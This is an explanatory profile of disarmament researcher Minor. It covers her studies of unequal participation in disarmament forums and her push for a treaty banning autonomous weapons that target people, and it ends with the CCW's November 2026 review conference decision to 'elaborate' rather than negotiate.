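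Women made up about a third of the other delegates when a woman led the delegation, and about a quarter when a man did. Appointing more women as leaders might bring more women into delegations, but a foreign ministry that promotes women may simply be more likely to appoint them both as leaders and as delegates. Minor acknowledged that the data could not show why the pattern occurred. She suggested, among other things, that programmes paying delegates' travel costs reserve half their budget for women and hold back any of that half left unspent.

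Lower-income countries were less likely to join treaties, attend meetings, speak or hold formal roles, and they sent smaller delegations when they attended. For example, 15% of low-income countries spoke across the February and May 2016 sessions of a UN working group on nuclear disarmament, compared with 40% of high-income countries, according to Article 36's *State participation at the UN nuclear talks*.

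In January 2016, Minor told diplomats in Geneva that countries' participation was most equal at meetings on landmines, cluster munitions and the humanitarian impact of nuclear weapons, and least equal at the CCW and the Conference on Disarmament, according to *Building broad-based initiatives on disarmament and the protection of civilians* (2016). She thought some ways of working might make it easier for poorer countries to take part. At the same event, her colleague Moyes cautioned that including more developing countries would not necessarily produce more voices for disarmament.

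Other organisations have continued this kind of research. Norwegian People's Aid's *New NPA report on participation in multilateral disarmament meetings* describes a later study of the same two gaps. The UN's disarmament research institute reports in *Women's meaningful participation* that men outnumber women two to one in these forums, and four to one among heads of delegation.

### Explosive weapons, education and civilian protection

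There is much less evidence of Minor's work on other subjects. The Forum on the Arms Trade lists her specialities as including explosive weapons in populated areas (the use of bombs, shells and rockets in places such as towns), but none of the publications it lists for her has explosive weapons in its title. Stop Killer Robots says she also did research and advocacy on protecting education, but gives no details.

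In May 2020, Article 36 published her paper on civilian protection more generally, *Protecting civilians as an international policy agenda: A snapshot from 2019*. The Forum lists it without the mark it uses for joint work, so she probably wrote it alone.

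## What has she argued about autonomous weapons, and what is her role in Stop Killer Robots?

Minor wants states to negotiate a treaty that bans autonomous weapons that target people or that people cannot properly control, and regulates the rest. She worked out this position at Article 36 and now promotes it as Head of Policy at Stop Killer Robots. In November 2026 a conference in Geneva ended without a commitment to negotiate such a treaty.

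### Two roles in one coalition

Before August 2025, Minor helped run the coalition without being employed by it. She represented Article 36 on its international steering group and sat on the steering group of the British campaign. She now works for the coalition under its executive director, Nicole van Rooijen, who is responsible for overall strategy.

The Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung, a German political foundation, published her two long papers on autonomous weapons under her own name in 2023 and 2025. She spoke for Article 36 in Parliament and at the UN in those years. Since she joined the staff of Stop Killer Robots, much of the policy work in her field has appeared under the coalition's name alone.

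### Which weapons she would ban

In *Written Evidence (AIW0017)*, sent to a House of Lords inquiry in April 2023, Minor defined autonomous weapons as weapons that attack whatever their sensors match to a "target profile". The profile represents the user's intended targets in code, for example as a heat shape, a radar signature or an object of a certain weight, but it will also match some things the user does not want to hit. She would drop the word "lethal", which the CCW attaches to these weapons, because any weapon can kill.

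The definition is broad enough to include missile defence systems that armed forces already use, so she does not propose to ban everything it covers. Her treaty would prohibit two groups of weapons:

- systems "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of a person", a phrase that also appears in the 1997 Mine Ban Treaty's definition of an anti-personnel mine;
- systems that users cannot adequately understand, cannot sufficiently limit in area or duration, or cannot otherwise keep under meaningful human control.

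States could keep other autonomous weapons but would have to follow rules that put meaningful human control into practice. For example, users would need to know which unintended objects match a weapon's target profile. They would also need to limit where and for how long the weapon operates, so that their legal judgement still fits the circumstances when it fires.

Some of the difficult cases appear in a list of questions that Article 36 drew up in 2019 and Minor put to the British government again in her evidence. One question is whether a weapon may change what it recognises as a target after someone has activated it. Another concerns profiles built by machine learning, where users know what the weapon is meant to find but not which physical features it responds to.

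Her main example in *Laws for LAWS* (Minor, 2023) was the loitering munition, an aircraft that circles over an area and can attack objects it detects. Suppose one searches for the signature of an air-defence radar. Her rules would probably let its users fly it for twenty minutes over a stretch of desert where they know there are no similar civilian radars, but probably not for hours over a port full of ships with similar radars. If it searched for human faces or body heat, she would ban it everywhere, however accurate it was. She was concerned about the Kargu-2, which a UN panel had reported in Libya, because its manufacturer was reportedly adding facial recognition.

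The extent to which such weapons are already in use is less clear than some campaign statements suggest. In *Code and Conflict* (Minor, 2025), she wrote that, based on public information, drones in Ukraine with advertised autonomous features seemed to have remained under direct human control when selecting and attacking targets. By August 2026, the coalition was saying that armed forces were deploying autonomous weapons there. That November, activists told the Associated Press that drones able to strike independently had appeared in a few instances, but not widely.

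### Why weapons that target people are singled out

Minor's two central concerns about autonomous weapons are the loss of human control and digital dehumanisation, the reduction of people to data. Rules on control do not resolve the second concern, because a commander could understand a weapon thoroughly, confine it to one hilltop for ten minutes, and still leave a sensor to select people to kill by their shape.

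Some of her reasons for a separate ban depend on what the technology can do. A system might reproduce racism, sexism or prejudice against disabled people, or use apparent gender or race as a sign that someone is a target. She also cites the ICRC's view that it is difficult to imagine combat in which using such weapons would not carry a significant risk of breaking the law, since civilians and wounded or surrendering soldiers may be nearby. Better sensors might reduce these risks, though recognising a surrender is hard. Her argument from dignity would apply even if a machine made no mistakes, because it would still treat a human being as an object.

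The proposed line depends on what triggers the weapon, which its designers can know in advance. But it would protect a soldier on foot more than a soldier in a tank, because a weapon that recognises tanks could remain legal under her proposal even though it would kill the crew. Anyone who objects to all killing that a machine initiates will find this hard to justify.

States have been slow to take up the ban. On 26 August 2024, Minor delivered Article 36's statement *No reason to delay negotiations* (2024) to the GGE. It praised the chair's draft as a good summary of the duties needed for human control, but said that weapons that target people were "completely missing" from it, as was human rights law. By May 2025, according to Minor, forty states had endorsed a conference summary from Vienna that recognised the targeting of people as a pressing ethical issue. The Caribbean states' organisation,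 CARICOM, had called for a ban, but the GGE still had not discussed the subject in detail.

She wants this ban to apply outside war as well. That would be difficult under the United Nations' *Convention on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Certain Conventional Weapons* (CCW, 1980), because Article 1 limits the convention and its protocols to armed conflict. A CCW protocol could stop an army from using a weapon that targets people, but would not cover police using it in peacetime.

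### Laws in place of guidelines

The first two summits on the responsible military use of AI, in The Hague and Seoul, produced a "call to action" and a "blueprint", neither legally binding. In a press release from the third, held in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, Stop Killer Robots (2026) quoted Minor as saying that unenforceable guidelines "aren't enough" and that states must make laws. She also applied the idea of digital dehumanisation more widely, calling it unacceptable for a weapon, or any other "military tool", to treat people as data points to be killed.

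The words "military tool" extend the demand beyond autonomous weapons. Armies also use decision-support systems, which suggest targets for a person to approve. Minor had written about reports that Israel used such systems to produce long lists of targets in Gaza, so quickly that the people approving them had little chance to make a real decision. She thought these nominally approved strikes differed little from strikes by an autonomous weapon outside meaningful human control. But a treaty confined to autonomous weapons would not cover them, because a person approves each target. In 2025 she described such a treaty as one part of a wider response.

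She also warned at A Coruña that technologies used in war often spread to policing and border management, "making anyone a potential victim of automated harm". The press release contains no example of this, but the risk helps explain why she wants a ban that applies in peacetime.

### Is existing law enough?

Britain and the United States argue that international humanitarian law, the law governing conduct in war, already covers autonomous weapons. It requires armed forces to distinguish civilians from military targets and forbids attacks expected to cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military advantage. A commander who launches an autonomous weapon still has to obey these rules.

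Minor accepts that the existing rules apply, but argues that they do not specify how long a single attack may last or how large an area it may cover, and autonomous weapons can extend both. If a weapon patrols a district all day, the commander makes one legal judgement in the morning, before anyone knows the circumstances of each strike. New limits on time and area would make the existing rules easier to apply. She also argues that humanitarian law does not address the harm to dignity when a machine processes people as targets, and cites European data protection law as evidence that governments have begun to regulate automated decisions in civilian life.

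The United States gave its fullest recent answer in a working paper of 4 November 2026. Edwards (2026) reported in *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* that the United States argued nobody had established that autonomous weapons were inherently indiscriminate, and that autonomy, used appropriately, could reduce the risk to civilians. It also argued that non-binding rules would be quicker to adopt and update than a treaty, and would avoid separate legal regimes for the countries that ratified one.

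The point about civilian safety is serious, but it doesn't defeat the case for limits on time and area, because a precise weapon could operate within those limits. The safety point conflicts more directly with her proposed ban on targeting people, which would rule out even a system that proved safer than soldiers. The argument about speed is weaker, since the same paper called for five more years of talks.

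The two sides are closer on many of the practical rules than their positions on a treaty suggest. A paper that the United States, Britain and four other countries submitted to the CCW in 2022 listed limits on the types of target and on the duration, area and scale of an operation. Minor described these limits as similar in content to those that other countries wanted to make law. Much of the dispute is therefore about whether the rules should be binding.

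### Should states leave the CCW?

In 2023 Minor thought that no meaningful agreement was possible in the CCW for the foreseeable future, because Russia in particular used the consensus rule as a veto. She urged willing states to negotiate through the UN General Assembly or in a separate process, with a deadline and no veto. Automated Decision Research, a monitoring project linked to the coalition, counted 86 countries that supported a binding agreement at that time, 11 that opposed one and 36 with no clear position. The number of supporters had reached 130 by August 2026.

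Minor expected some major producers of autonomous weapons to stay out of a treaty, but thought it would still give others a standard for judging those producers. The Dutch government, which supported international regulation, doubted that a treaty without the major military powers would be effective. Recent events lend that doubt some support. In 2025 Minor noted that some countries were leaving, or considering leaving, the treaties on anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions over security concerns. She argued that such tensions made clear rules more necessary, since countries that misread each other's high-speed weapons could escalate a crisis by accident.

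After joining the coalition's staff, she wrote more favourably about the CCW but did not commit to it as the forum for a treaty. In a signed post, *Will states take the next step in 2026?* (Stop Killer Robots, 2025), she called the convention an important part of international law and condemned efforts to undermine it, but wrote that getting a treaty mattered more than where states negotiated it. She was encouraged that 46 states, including some with a declared military interest in autonomous weapons, now considered the GGE's draft a sufficient basis for negotiations.

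### The August 2026 briefing and Article 8

*Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (Stop Killer Robots, 2026) sets out the coalition's demands for the CCW's November review conference. The coalition presents the briefing as its own, naming no author and listing Minor as the contact. Given her job, she very likely worked on it, but how much she wrote is unknown.

The coalition asked states to give themselves one year to negotiate a legal instrument, using the GGE's draft as a starting point. It preferred that states decide by consensus to negotiate a new CCW protocol. If that failed, it suggested using Article 8 of the convention, under which 65 or more of the 128 parties could trigger a negotiating conference.

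The United Nations text largely supports this account. Any party may propose a protocol on a category of weapons that the existing protocols do not cover. The UN Secretary-General then asks all the parties whether to hold a conference. If "a majority, that shall not be less than eighteen" agrees, he must promptly convene one and invite all states, including those outside the CCW. The wording could mean a majority of all parties or only of those that reply, but 65 would satisfy either reading.

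The difficulty comes when the conference has to adopt a protocol, which it must do "in the same manner as this Convention". Article 8 does not define that manner, and opponents could argue that it means consensus. A majority could therefore start negotiations over Russia's objection and still face a dispute over whether Russia could block the result. The coalition did not discuss this problem in its briefing. An adopted protocol would take effect six months after twenty states had consented to it, and would bind only those that consented.

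The coalition also reported that 66 CCW parties were ready to negotiate on the basis of the GGE's draft, one more than Article 8 seems to require. These states had said that the draft was good enough and that they wanted to move towards negotiations, but they had not said that they would use Article 8 to do so against the wishes of Russia and the United States. Some may have supported a CCW process precisely because it includes those countries. Under Article 8, each state would have to tell the Secretary-General that it wanted a conference, and two refusals would bring the number below the threshold.

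Support grew slightly during the GGE's last session, which ended on 5 September. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) put it at 76 states, 70 of them CCW parties. The draft became weaker, although the coalition had asked states to prevent this. It kept a reference to human control and judgement, but Russia, the United States and others secured the removal of ethical considerations and the references to design and development. The draft also now dealt only with humanitarian law, which made it still less likely to satisfy Minor's demands on human rights.

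In late October, 163 states supported a General Assembly committee's resolution on autonomous weapons, according to Stop Killer Robots' *Latest news*. The number had barely changed since 2023, when more than 160 voted for a similar resolution. Voting for a resolution does not commit a state to a treaty.

### The Review Conference of November 2026

The conference opened on 16 November and ended early on Saturday the 21st. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed negotiating a binding protocol on autonomous weapons by 2028, and a clear majority backed the plan early in the week, according to Løvold (2026) in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. About a dozen states, like the coalition, wanted to finish within a year.

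Russia objected to the agenda on the first day and resisted formal negotiations throughout. The United States proposed five years of work on voluntary rules. EU diplomats told Politico that Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel also resisted binding rules (Stanciuc, 2026, *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*). France wanted a document with binding and non-binding parts, and Germany preferred an "international instrument" to a binding protocol.

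Løvold, whose newsletter belongs to the advocacy group Lex International, described how the text weakened overnight. Treaty supporters gave up "protocol" for "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements". At about 2 a.m. they offered to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly rejected both "negotiate" and the reference to prohibitions. By 3:30 a.m. "negotiate" had become "elaborate", and the prohibitions and restrictions were gone.

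| | Coalition's demand in August | Decision in November |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Negotiate | "Elaborate" |
| Result | A legally binding instrument | An instrument whose legal force is undecided |
| Time | One year | A report back in 2028 |
| If a state objects | Use Article 8 or another forum | Continue by consensus |

The decision does not rule out a binding protocol, but any state can still block one. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called it a "significant achievement" but conceded that people might see the glass as half empty, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Stop Killer Robots called it a "watered-down mandate". Van Rooijen spoke for the coalition in the press, and Minor does not appear to have commented publicly under her own name.

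In May 2025, however, Minor had predicted that the CCW would not agree to negotiate a binding treaty. A Brazilian diplomat told Politico that countries such as Ireland, Brazil, Belgium and Austria softened their positions in the final hours because they feared leaving with nothing. I doubt, therefore, that all the states that said they were ready to negotiate would use Article 8 to force negotiations. They can still try, because the convention lets any party propose a protocol "at any time", or they can negotiate outside the CCW, as Minor had suggested earlier.
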